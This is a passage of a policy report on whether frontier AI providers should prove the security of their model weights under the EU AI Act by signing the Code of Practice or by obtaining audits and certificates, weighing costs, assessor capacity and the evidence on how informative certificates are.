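An auditor usually charges tens of thousands of euros for a security certificate, and signing the Code is free. The price of either route is small for a company that can afford to train one of the largest AI models. But a provider also has to spend staff time and reveal information about its defences, and its products may be delayed. These burdens can be much greater than the fees.

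The defences themselves are a separate matter. Article 55 requires adequate protection from every provider of a model with systemic risk, so a company needs guarded servers and encrypted weights whichever route it takes. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies the proposal for a new Cybersecurity Act, separates "adjustment costs", which a company incurs to meet requirements, from "administrative costs", which it incurs to document and prove that it meets them. Choosing between the Code and a certificate mainly changes the administrative costs. They fall into six parts:

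- **Preparation:** the staff time a company spends collecting evidence, writing documents and answering questions.
- **Assessor's fee:** what it pays auditors, testers or accountants.
- **Delay:** the profit it loses if a model reaches the market later because an assessment is unfinished.
- **Disclosure:** the added risk of theft because more people know how it guards its weights.
- **Repetition:** the cost of proving the same thing again to another authority or customer.
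- **Enforcement:** the probability of a fine multiplied by its likely size.

BusinessEurope also counts the cost of the changes a company makes to its products and organisation to fit a scheme. This is a cost of certification only if the company wouldn't have needed the changes for its security anyway.

### What assessors charge

The European Commission estimates that an ISO/IEC 27001 audit costs €10,000 to €50,000 and uses the midpoint, €30,000, as the average. For a cloud security certificate, it estimates €5,000 to €160,000, based on national schemes in France, Germany, Spain and Italy. Larger companies pay more because auditors need more days to cover more staff and sites.

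These official figures are weakly sourced. The ISO price comes from three articles published by companies that sell security or compliance services. One source for the cloud schemes was apparently found through ChatGPT, since its web address still contains the tag that ChatGPT adds to links. The figures are plausible as orders of magnitude, but they describe ordinary businesses. A company with thousands of staff and several data centres could well pay more than €50,000.

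They also don't carry over directly to other kinds of assessment. The fee for a SOC 2 report depends on how many of the five categories the company includes, and a Type 2 report takes more work than a Type 1.

The chipmaker pays the laboratory and the certification body for Common Criteria testing and recovers the money through its prices, so a provider that buys certified chips pays only indirectly. If an evaluation cost €500,000 (an invented figure) and the chipmaker sold a million chips, that would add 50 cents to the cost of each chip. A provider would pay the full cost only if it designed its own security chip or wanted a certificate for its own software.

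The most expensive assessment would be a realistic attempt to steal the weights. The weakest outside attacker that the Code lets a signatory plan for has a budget of €1 million. Hiring outside testers to fully imitate that attacker could cost as much, which is 20 to 100 times the Commission's price for an ISO audit. Testers can save time if the company gives them the design documents and logins that a real attacker would first have to steal. Even so, a €30,000 audit is cheap largely because the auditors don't try to break in.

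Prices for AI security services vary widely. *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), a survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, asked AI security firms what one customer pays per year for their most popular services. Of 236 services, 37% cost £50,000 or more and 35% cost nothing. For ordinary software security, 7% of services cost £50,000 or more and 39% cost less than £5,000. Many firms said they price each job separately because customers' needs differ.

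DSIT concludes that cost is unlikely to be a major barrier for smaller developers. That may be true of a company that adds a chatbot to its website, but the conclusion is less reassuring for the developer of a model that criminals would spend €1 million to steal, because a free service is unlikely to include a team of skilled people trying to break in.

### Certifying each model or the whole company

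Providers now release models faster than anyone could assess them individually. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

If each model needed its own certificate and each certificate took three months, a provider working at Google's pace would have about seven more models ready before the first certificate arrived. With enough assessors working in parallel, it could still release models at the same rate, but each would reach customers three months late. Competitors also release models every few weeks, so many of the provider's models would be outdated by the time they were released.

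Some kinds of assessment are likely to take longer than three months. A SOC 2 Type 2 report typically covers at least three months of records, so accountants couldn't produce one for a newly built system. If a scheme were as strict about product changes as the EUCC, a provider that fine-tuned a certified model would have to go back to the certification body.

DIGITALEUROPE's *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026), a position paper by a trade association for digital technology companies, describes a "security paradox" in product certification. If a company repairs a flaw in its certified server software, the certificate still covers the flawed version, and the repaired version has none until someone reviews it. A customer that insists on certified software then has a reason to keep using the flawed version. DIGITALEUROPE wants certificates to allow for continuous updates and repairs.

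A certificate for the organisation avoids most of this. The security of the weights depends mainly on the company's servers, encryption keys, staff and access rules, which change much less from one release to the next than the models do. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate lasts three years. A company releasing four models every seven weeks would release about 90 in that time, and the certificate would cover all of them if the company kept them on systems within the certificate's scope.

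Companies change too. A provider might pass its surveillance audit in March 2028 and start training in a newly rented data centre in April. If it didn't ask the auditors to extend the scope, they might not look at the new site until March 2029, or at all. Still, one extra audit for a new site costs far less than an assessment for every model.

Waiting for a first certificate can still delay a release, especially when a young company starts preparing shortly before its first big one. The company can reduce the problem by starting early or by getting a SOC 2 Type 1 report first. Once it has the certificate, renewals don't need to delay releases.

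### What signing the Code costs

A signatory pays no assessor unless it brings in outside reviewers. Its main expense is the staff time needed to write and update the Framework and the Model Reports, keep records and answer the AI Office's questions.

The European Commission cites a survey by Drata, a company that sells compliance software, in which organisations typically spent 1,000 to 4,999 hours a year proving that they met security requirements. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about half to almost three full-time jobs. The survey covered security compliance in general, so it is only a rough guide, but the security part of a signatory's work probably falls within that range. The Commission values this time at €56,500 per person per year. Security engineers at leading AI companies are likely to cost several times as much.

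Frequent releases add work under the Code as well, since every new model needs a Model Report. Much of the extra work on security is copying earlier descriptions, because the same servers and staff usually protect all of a company's unreleased models. But someone still has to check that the old description is correct, and that check is easy to skip when four models are due in seven weeks.

The Code allows small and medium-sized companies to give less detail in their Model Reports, which saves them some writing, but they still have to meet the objectives for protecting the weights. The EU's usual definition covers companies with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A laboratory with 150 staff, €20 million in sales and €1 billion from investors could therefore qualify, as long as no larger company owned too much of it.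 The AI Office could then get less detail about weights that are as attractive to thieves as a much bigger competitor's.

The risk from disclosure is harder to quantify. A signatory gives the AI Office a list of all its security measures, which would be very useful to a spy. ISO auditors learn much of the same information, but mostly on the company's premises, and the certificate reveals very little. Customers who receive a SOC 2 report promise to keep it confidential, but there may be hundreds of them, so the company must be careful about what it describes there.

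A provider that relies on certification reveals its defences to both its auditors and the AI Office, because the Office expects a report from non-signatories too. A company that cares mainly about secrecy would do better to sign the Code and avoid assessors, though it would lose the chance that an outsider would spot a weakness.

### Whether there are enough assessors

The UK had 111 AI security firms in 2026, up from 66 a year earlier, according to DSIT. Assessors for an AI scheme could come from firms like these, though they are not accredited certifiers. Penetration testing is their most common service. Smaller firms typically offer only one or two services specific to AI, and 27% of the firms surveyed don't help customers dispose of data and models safely. Some described their methods as experimental or at the proof-of-concept stage. Two firms assessing the same company might therefore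 do quite different work.

Finding skilled people is harder than getting accredited. The European Commission puts the cost at €4,000 to €20,000 per accreditation, part of which recurs every year or two. *Defragmenting international cybersecurity regulations* (Evans and Noro, 2026), a policy paper that Microsoft supported, notes that more than half of European companies had difficulty finding suitable candidates for cybersecurity jobs in 2024.

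The Code's drafters expected 5 to 15 providers, and certifying them wouldn't take many people. If 15 providers each needed ten testers for two months a year, that would be 25 full-time jobs. Europe surely has 25 people who could do this work, but the testers would have to be skilled enough to imitate a well-funded criminal group, independent of the companies they test, and trustworthy enough to be told where the model weights are stored. AI companies are also likely to offer them jobs.

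Governments would also need staff to supervise a new certification scheme. The Commission estimates an average of five people in each member state, or 135 people and €7.6 million a year if all 27 take part. For a scheme with 15 customers, that would be more than €500,000 a year per customer and over five officials for every tester. The cost could be lower, because the average comes from schemes with many more customers and member states could leave the work to a few national authorities. Still, a separate EU scheme for the largest AI models would be expensive to supervise. A scheme that also covered other companies with valuable secrets would spread the cost.

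### One certificate for many laws

Companies often complain more about having to repeat an audit than about its price. NIS 2 is a directive, so each member state has to write it into national law. Only 14 had fully done so by mid-2025, according to Evans and Noro. A company operating across the EU can face up to 27 versions, and some companies keep separate compliance teams for different countries. A single security incident can also require reports under NIS 2, the Cyber Resilience Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, each with its own deadline and definitions.

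Like BusinessEurope, DIGITALEUROPE wants one European certificate to be enough for several laws. It also wants companies with equivalent international certificates to get a presumption of conformity or a smaller assessment. It proposes limiting cyber posture certificates to particular activities, services or assets. A narrower scope would save a lot of auditing for a company like Google, which runs a search engine as well as training models. But the certificate would be useful for the AI Act only if it covered the research systems that hold unreleased weights.

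Model providers have less to gain from this than banks or power companies, at least as far as Article 55 is concerned, because only the Commission enforces the article and a provider therefore already deals with a single authority for the whole EU. A provider may still have to prove its security again under other EU laws, for example if it also sells cloud services, and to customers and governments elsewhere.

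A certificate has an advantage there. A corporate customer in Japan probably knows what ISO/IEC 27001 is, whereas a signatory to the Code makes its commitments to the AI Office. Governments can also agree to accept each other's assessments. Evans and Noro give the example of Singapore and South Korea, which agreed to recognise each other's cybersecurity labels for consumer smart products.

The Commission has considered the AI Act in this context. According to the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, its consultation on the new Cybersecurity Act asked how to harmonise and reduce security requirements in ten EU laws, including the AI Act. But the savings that the Commission went on to calculate come entirely from changes related to NIS 2. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) advertises savings for businesses of up to €14.6 billion, which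 the full report breaks down as follows:

| Source of the saving | Amount over five years |
|---|---|
| About 28,700 companies no longer have to comply with NIS 2 | €13.5 billion |
| About 22,500 mid-sized companies face lighter supervision | €1.06 billion |
| Companies replace two national audits with one cyber posture certificate | €0.03 billion |

Certifying once for several authorities accounts for about 0.2% of the total. The Commission assumes that an audit costs €30,000, that a company supervised in two countries needs two, and that 1,000 companies will replace them with a single certificate, saving €30 million a year. It expects no certificates before 2032, the last year its estimate covers. If all of the roughly 5,000 companies it thinks would be interested took part, they would save €150 million a year, which is still small next to the other items.

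The biggest item depends on the Drata survey. The European Commission multiplied the survey's midpoint, about 3,000 hours, by the average salary to get €94,355 per company per year. The saving would be €4.5 billion with the survey's lowest number of hours and €22.5 billion with its highest. The Commission also assumes that only 10% of this cost is administrative, although by its own definition all the time spent on proving compliance should be. It acknowledges that companies released from NIS 2 may let their security weaken and suffer more incidents, but it couldn't estimate that cost.

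The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first draft in September 2025 and approved a revised version with reservations in November. It still found that the estimates of benefits were not clear and robust enough, and asked for a sensitivity analysis of the main costs to show how much the results change when the assumptions do.

Parliament's research service, the EPRS, was more favourable about the case for reform. It found the need for a new law well supported, according to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*, a summary of EPRS's *Revision of the Cybersecurity Act* (2026). But it criticised the Commission for omitting a separate section on proportionality and for presenting policy options that partly build on one another, which makes them hard to compare.

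BusinessEurope objects to new fees that ENISA could charge for maintaining certification schemes, and can't see how they fit with the promised savings. The sums are small, since the Commission expects the fees to raise €1.3 million to €1.7 million over five years. Assessors would pay them and would probably pass them on. BusinessEurope has a stronger case for giving ENISA 24 months to draft a scheme instead of 12, because the Commission itself expects developing a scheme to take two to two and a half years under the new rules, compared with more than four now.

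The largest cost estimates concern the proposal's restrictions on suppliers, so they are little help to an AI company estimating the price of a certificate. In *Security concerns, not economics, drive cybersecurity rules revision, EU Commission says*, Tar (2026) reports that Chinese business groups put the cost of the planned changes at up to €368 billion over five years. The Commission's estimate, which covers only mobile network operators, is €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year for three years.

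### Adding up the costs

A provider's yearly cost for either route is a simple sum:

*total = preparation + assessor's fee + delay + disclosure + repetition + enforcement*

Take a large provider with a turnover of €10 billion last year and a small one with €20 million. Each compares signing the Code with relying on an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. All the inputs are invented, except those with a source:

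- **Preparation:** An hour of staff time costs the large provider €100 and the small one €50. For the certificates they need 5,000 and 1,000 hours, the two ends of the range in the Drata survey. They also need 2,000 and 1,000 hours to compare their measures with the Code. Signing the Code takes 4,000 and 1,000 hours.
- **Assessor's fee:** The ISO audit costs €50,000 and €10,000, the two ends of the Commission's range. The SOC 2 report costs €100,000 and €30,000.
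- **Delay:** There is none, because both providers already have their certificates when they release a model.
- **Disclosure:** A theft would cost €2 billion and €50 million. What a signatory discloses adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of theft per year, and the certificate route adds twice that, because auditors also learn about the defences.
- **Repetition:** Answering other authorities and customers costs €100,000 and €20,000. Certificates halve it.
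- **Enforcement:** A fine would be a third of the maximum, so €100 million and €5 million. The yearly chance of one is 0.5% for a signatory and 1% for a provider relying on certificates.

| Yearly cost in thousands of euros | Large, Code | Large, certificates | Small, Code | Small, certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 400 | 700 | 50 | 100 |
| Assessor's fee | 0 | 150 | 0 | 40 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
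| Disclosure | 200 | 400 | 5 | 10 |
| Repetition | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Enforcement | 500 | 1,000 | 25 | 50 |
| **Total** | **1,200** | **2,300** | **100** | **210** |

The maximum fine depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which can be far below the "annualised" revenue that AI companies often publicise. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If the large provider earned €2 billion last month, its annualised revenue would be €24 billion, but the maximum fine would be 3% of last year's €10 billion, or €300 million, rather than €720 million. In EU competition cases, the relevant year is the one before the decision. If the same rule applies here, the maximum for a fast-growing company would rise each year that the case continued.

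The large provider's €150,000 in fees is 0.05% of its maximum fine. Assuming a fine of €100 million, the fees are worth paying if they reduce the yearly chance of a fine by at least 0.15 percentage points. The small provider would need a reduction of at least 0.8 points, because its fees are higher relative to the fine it risks.

Fees weigh more on small companies, making up 19% of the small provider's certificate costs and under 7% of the large one's. Hiring an outside team to imitate the Code's minimum attacker for €1 million would raise the small provider's total to about 6% of its turnover, while the large one's would still be about 0.03%.

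Delay matters to both providers. Suppose that holding back a new model costs the large provider €2 million a day and the small one €10,000. The large provider would lose as much as it pays in fees in under two hours, and the small one would do so in four days. If every model had to wait three months for a certificate, each release would cost them €180 million and €900,000. Both would reject such a scheme whatever an assessor charged, since even for the small provider a single delay would cost more than four times as much as everything else in its column.

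Small providers also have more reason to fear a fine than the table suggests. The maximum is never less than €15 million, which is three-quarters of the small provider's turnover, while for the large provider the maximum is 3% of turnover. The Commission has to set fines proportionately and would be unlikely to go that high, but even the assumed fine of €5 million could bankrupt the small provider. The table doesn't reflect that risk because it multiplies the fine by a small probability. BusinessEurope makes a similar complaint about the penalties in the proposed Cybersecurity Act, which it thinks the Commission designed with very large companies in mind.

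In the table, the Code costs both providers about half as much as certificates. Much of that difference disappears if they already hold the certificates because corporate customers ask for them. Without the fees and the hours spent preparing for the audits, the certificate route would cost the large provider €1.65 million and the small one €120,000. If both routes also carried the same risk of a fine, the certificate route would cost €1.15 million and €95,000, slightly less than the Code.

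For a provider that already has certificates, the choice depends mainly on how differently the AI Office treats providers that haven't signed the Code of Practice. There have been no fines so far, so nobody can calculate the difference in risk. A provider that doesn't sign must also separately prove that it meets the other duties in Article 55, which could easily take more work than the whole security part.

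## Whether a certificate or a signature is good evidence of security

The AI Office should treat a provider according to how much it can learn from the provider's certificate or signature. It can learn nothing from a certificate or signature that insecure companies can get as easily as secure ones. Economists have studied this problem for more than fifty years, mostly in markets where the seller knows more than the buyer.

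George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons" used the example of second-hand cars. Suppose half the cars on sale are good and half are bad. A buyer would pay €10,000 for a good one and €4,000 for a bad one, but can't tell them apart and so offers the average, €7,000. Owners of good cars value them at €8,000, so they keep them. Only bad cars are left on sale, and the price falls to €4,000. The good cars stay unsold even though they are worth more to buyers than to their owners.

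Customers of AI companies can't see how secure a provider is. A provider that spends €50 million on protecting its model weights can't easily charge more than one that spends €5 million, so it has less reason to spend the money.

Michael Spence described a partial solution in 1973, which economists call signalling. In his model, employers can't see how able job applicants are, but able people find it easier to get a degree. Employers can therefore learn something about an applicant from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people don't find it worth the effort to get one.

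### When a signal separates secure companies from insecure ones

Suppose a security certificate is worth €5 million a year to a provider because it brings in customers and saves some questions from regulators. Applying costs €1 million in staff time and testers' fees, whether or not the provider passes. (All the figures are invented.) Applying then pays if:

*chance of passing × €5 million > €1 million*

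Applying is therefore worthwhile only if the provider has a better than 20% chance of passing. A secure provider that passes 95% of the time would gain €3.75 million on average. An insecure provider with a 10% chance would lose €500,000 on average, so it doesn't apply. If the assessors are so lax that the insecure provider has a 60% chance, it would gain €2 million on average and applies too.

How well a certificate distinguishes the secure company from the insecure one depends on how often the assessors catch the insecure one, not on the fee, since both pay the same. The assessors also have to be stricter if the certificate is worth more. If it were worth €20 million a year, even the company with a 10% chance of passing would apply. If the EU let one certificate count under several laws, as business groups want, insecure companies would have more reason to seek one.

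Signing the Code differs from certification because no company can fail. A secure company and an insecure one can both sign for free, and both have to write the reports. Signing costs the insecure company more only if the AI Office later learns from its reports how weak its security is. Suppose signing is worth €5 million a year, the reports cost €400,000 and the likely fine is €100 million. The insecure company then loses money by signing only if that raises its yearly chance of a fine by more than 4.6 percentage points. Signing might even lower that chance, because the AI Office plans to send more questions to companies that haven't signed. A signature is therefore good evidence of security only if the AI Office reads the reports so critically that a company with weak security would rather not submit them.

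Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, gives a simple test for whether a signal is informative. It follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

*P(secure | signal) = P(signal | secure) × P(secure) ÷ P(signal)*

A certificate or signature raises the probability that a company is secure only if secure companies have it more often than insecure ones. The increase depends on the ratio between the two rates. The table assumes that the AI Office initially gives a provider a 60% chance of being secure. The rates in the table are again invented.

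| Evidence | Secure companies that have it | Insecure companies that have it | Chance that a company with it is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate with a scope the company chose | 95% | 70% | 67% |
| Withstood a serious attempt to steal the weights | 80% | 15% | 89% |
| A seal that mostly weak companies want | 30% | 60% | 43% |

If the signature, the certificate and the test were independent, a company that had all three would have a 92% chance of being secure. The test alone gives 89%, so the other two add very little. A company with the seal in the last row is less likely to be secure than one about which the AI Office knows nothing. Edelman found such a seal in use.

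### Seals on untrustworthy websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from an organisation called TRUSTe. Edelman, an economist at Harvard Business School, examined whether these sites deserved more trust than others, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and check them for spyware.

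Among roughly half a million popular sites, SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of those with the TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity and whether they were commercial, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways of failing the tests.

TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, and the sites it certified paid its fees. It had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received after January 2003 required a member to change anything. The seal also became less reliable over time. TRUSTe started with reputable companies that wanted to avoid government regulation of privacy. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, but 3.4%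 of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were. Edelman had no ratings from the 1990s, so he assumed that sites hadn't changed their behaviour.

BBBOnLine, a competing seal run by a business association, checked applicants in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the average rate. The numbers are small and the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it could be chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

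TRUSTe (2006) rejected these findings, which Edelman had presented before publishing them. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. But an organisation can turn away 12% of applicants and still admit many bad ones. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe assessed different things. A site could keep every promise in its privacy policy and still flood its users with email. Edelman accepts this difference, but argues that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. He discloses that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

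The AI Office could make the same mistake as those users by taking an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for a provider's sales department as a sign that the provider protects its research servers. It is less likely to do so, because it can read the certificate's scope and ask for the audit report. Edelman attributes the survival of worthless seals to users who learn slowly or never learn. The AI Office deals with the same few companies year after year, so it has many more chances to notice when a certificate means little.

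### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from factories. In Gujarat, a state in western India, plants with a high potential for pollution must submit an emissions audit every year, and under the usual system the plant chooses and pays the auditor. The rules look strict, since the regulator can disqualify auditors who file false reports, and a firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

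Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

- **Choice of auditor:** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- **Payment:** A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements. The other plants paid about 24,000 rupees, less than proper measurements usually cost, so some auditors presumably made up their readings.
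- **Spot checks:** Engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses:** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely showed a pollution reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the difference. Plants under the new system then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

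Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, a plant can still pay them on the side for a good report. If someone checks their work but the plant still chooses its auditor, auditors can win customers by being known as lenient.

Companies also choose and pay their own auditors for ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports. The EUCC scheme for products is closer to Gujarat's reformed system, but the manufacturer still pays, and spot checks need to cover only 4% of certificates a year, compared with 20% of readings in Gujarat.

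SOC audits, which include SOC 2, are a major business for accounting firms. Schoenfeld reports in *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* that about 29% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 have them, and that the audits are associated with about $900,000 a year in extra fees to the auditor. Schoenfeld sees little danger in these fees, because SOC audits follow the same independence rules as audits of financial statements.

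Those rules limit the ties between auditor and client, but the client still decides whom to hire next year. Duflo and colleagues cite research on credit ratings that suggests this matters. The research compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business to lose.

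The Gujarat audits may make the problem look worse than it is for cybersecurity. The regulator thought the audits were useless and barely read them, and the price suggests that plants were often buying a document rather than a measurement. A factory also has little reason to want an honest pollution audit, because its neighbours breathe the smoke. A company is harmed when it gets hacked, so it has some reason to want its auditors to find the weak points. Large accounting firms also have more to lose from a scandal than a small audit firm in Gujarat.

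Self-interest is a weaker safeguard when a company is protecting the weights of a dangerous model. Much of the harm from a theft would fall on others, so the company has less reason to demand a strict audit than the public would like.

### Whether certified organisations have fewer incidents

A more direct way to judge a certificate is to count break-ins. The best-known figures are for Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed scheme that covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. For the standard certificate, an assessor reviews an organisation's answers to a questionnaire. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems.

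Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) repeats a 2022 figure that certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre later put the difference at 92%, using data from the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. The UK government cited the 92% figure in 2026 as proof that the scheme works.

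If certified organisations make fewer insurance claims, that doesn't prove the certificate made them more secure, because organisations choose whether to get it. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, just over 31,000 organisations were certified out of more than 5 million that could be, or about 0.6%. The few that volunteer are probably more careful than average. Suppose careful organisations make 1 claim per 1,000 policies a year and careless ones make 9. If every certified organisation is careful and half of the uncertified ones are, the uncertified ones make 5 claims per 1,000 policies on average. The certified ones would then make 80% fewer claims even if the certificate had no effect.

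The users surveyed by Pye Tait Consulting thought they would very likely have introduced the controls anyway, which fits this explanation, though people tend to judge their own habits favourably. The free insurance is also open only to organisations with a turnover below £20 million, so the data come mostly from small organisations.

Self-selection is less of a problem for the AI Office than for the UK government, which wants to know whether the scheme makes organisations safer. The AI Office wants to know whether a particular provider is secure, and a certificate that only careful companies get is good evidence of that, even if getting it doesn't make them safer. But it stops being good evidence once careless companies have a strong reason to want it. In the survey, 35% of certified organisations said they first got the certificate mainly because government contracts required it.

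The wealth management company St. James's Place required its partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and the NCSC reports that they had about 80% fewer security incidents. Because the firms hadn't volunteered, the drop can't be explained only by careful firms choosing to get certified. But there was no comparison group, and St. James's Place may well have tightened other security measures at the same time.

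Laboratory-style tests are even less reliable. Such and colleagues invented four companies and checked how many of 200 randomly chosen software vulnerabilities would affect them. Of the 137 that did, the Cyber Essentials controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5%. The review *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) criticises this test because it assumes that companies install updates on time and that attackers choose vulnerabilities at random. In practice, attackers use only about 5% of vulnerabilities and pick the ones that work best.

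*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* also compares 18 studies of real organisations, 11 of them from industry. Across the studies, companies that exposed fewer systems to the internet and installed updates quickly had fewer incidents. How a company implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has it. For example, asking for a second proof of identity at login cut the risk to individual Microsoft accounts by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh studied eleven controls across whole companies, this one had the weakest association with insurance claims. This may be because companies don't apply it everywhere.

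Certification could easily miss that difference. An auditor may confirm that a provider requires a second proof of identity without noticing that the provider exempted an old research server.

There is less evidence on ISO/IEC 27001. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, by Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, summarises earlier research, most of it on why companies adopt the standard. A few studies measured financial effects instead. Share prices didn't react significantly when 32 US companies announced certification, and a study of 25 European and US companies found no benefit either. Another study found that share prices rose after 111 announcements, and a fourth found higher profitability among 143 listed US companies. None of these studies measured whether certified companies suffered fewer breaches. Share prices reflect what investors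 believe, and investors can't see a company's security any better than its customers can.

In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 42% of the 53 organisations that had an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials said that they met only some of the five basic controls. With so few organisations, the true share could be anywhere from about 29% to 55%. The answers were also self-reported, and some organisations may have had other measures that served the same purpose. Still, the figure suggests that a company can satisfy auditors with how it manages security and have gaps in the basics.

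The survey also found that organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their security as certified ones, but less worried about attacks (3.7 out of 10, compared with 5.8). Pye Tait Consulting suspects they were overconfident. The IT manager of Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, said that the external assessment for Cyber Essentials Plus had revealed problems the company could then fix. Both are reasons to doubt a signatory's own judgement that it does not need outside reviewers.

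### What carries over to a few AI companies

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary attacks. The NCSC compares the attacks that Cyber Essentials should stop to a thief trying a front door to see if it is unlocked. Controls that work well against such opportunists are less effective against the well-funded professional team that the Code's signatories must plan for. In a study of Google accounts cited in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, login checks tied to a particular device stopped 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones.

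Nobody can repeat the insurance comparison for AI companies. Suppose there were 14 providers, half had a certificate, and the certificate cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 5%. Over five years, one would expect 3.5 thefts among the uncertified providers and 1.75 among the certified ones. Chance alone could easily produce such a gap, even if every victim noticed the theft and reported it. The AI Office will never see enough thefts to judge a certificate by its results, so it will have to judge it by what the assessors did.

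Firms that test AI companies have the same conflict of interest, and it may be worse. An ISO auditor with a thousand clients can afford to lose one, but a specialist firm that tests AI companies may have only three, and losing one could cost it a third of its income. But the audits would be easy to check. In Gujarat, a spot check had an 89% chance of including at least one false reading from an auditor with ten, but only a 36% chance for an auditor with two. With so few AI providers, a regulator could repeat part of every audit instead of checking only a sample of audits.

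Randomly assigning testers to AI providers would be harder than assigning auditors was in Gujarat, which had dozens of approved audit firms. Few firms could imitate the minimum attacker that the Code expects providers to defend against. A tester assigned to a provider might also have recently worked for its main competitor.

Pollution measurements are easier to repeat than security tests. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two teams that try to steal the same model weights may use different methods, so if only one succeeds, the other wasn't necessarily dishonest. Some parts of a security audit do have a right answer. For example, a second team can count the copies of the weights on a sample of servers and compare the result with the provider's registry.

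A credence good is something whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it, such as a car repair. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) is a theoretical economics paper about two AI companies that compete on price. Each can offer an ordinary model or a more reliable one, which is slower and costs more to develop and run. The provider of a reliable model can pay for certification, which is always truthful, but only some users understand it. The others choose by price and speed.

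In this example with invented numbers, two companies compete for 100 million users, and even the most loyal customers of either would switch for a discount of €1. One company's more reliable model saves each user €2 in errors, but it is €0.30 more expensive per user to run and costs each user €0.10 in waiting time. Without certification, 20% of users recognise its advantage. If that company spends €50 million × *x*² on certification, the share rises by 50 × *x* percentage points.

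According to the model's formulas, the company would do best to spend about €7 million on certification, after which 39% of users would recognise the advantage. Its profit would rise from €50 million to about €56 million, before development costs, but companies and users together would gain about €83 million. If developing the reliable model cost €30 million, neither company would develop it, even though society would be better off if one did. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

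The paper is theoretical and contains no data on AI companies. It also concerns reliability, and the trap is worse for security. A user who understands certification will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, because the user benefits. Someone who buys a chatbot subscription gains little if the provider guards its weights better, since the likely victims of a theft are other people. Even if every customer understood a security certificate, few would pay extra for it. Large corporate customers might, but mostly because they worry about their own data. The incentive to protect the weights therefore has to come largely from the provider's fear of losing them and from the law.

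Zhang and colleagues find that liability for harm works even when users don't understand quality, because it changes a company's costs directly. The fines in the AI Act could work similarly, but only if the Commission can detect poor security. The model assumes that certificates are honest, so its results don't cover dishonest ones.

### The case for each route

The best argument for certification is that an outside assessor examines the provider's systems and can find problems that an official in Brussels can't find by reading the provider's report. The provider also has less influence over the assessor's report than over one it writes itself.

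Certificates are limited as evidence because the provider chooses the assessor, pays for the assessment and usually sets its scope. They also tend to give little detail. Theoretical work that Edelman cites finds that certifiers usually prefer to reveal only whether something passes a minimum standard, so a company that barely passed gets the same certificate as one that passed easily. SOC reports are more detailed, and Schoenfeld mentions one on Amazon Web Services that covers 92 controls.

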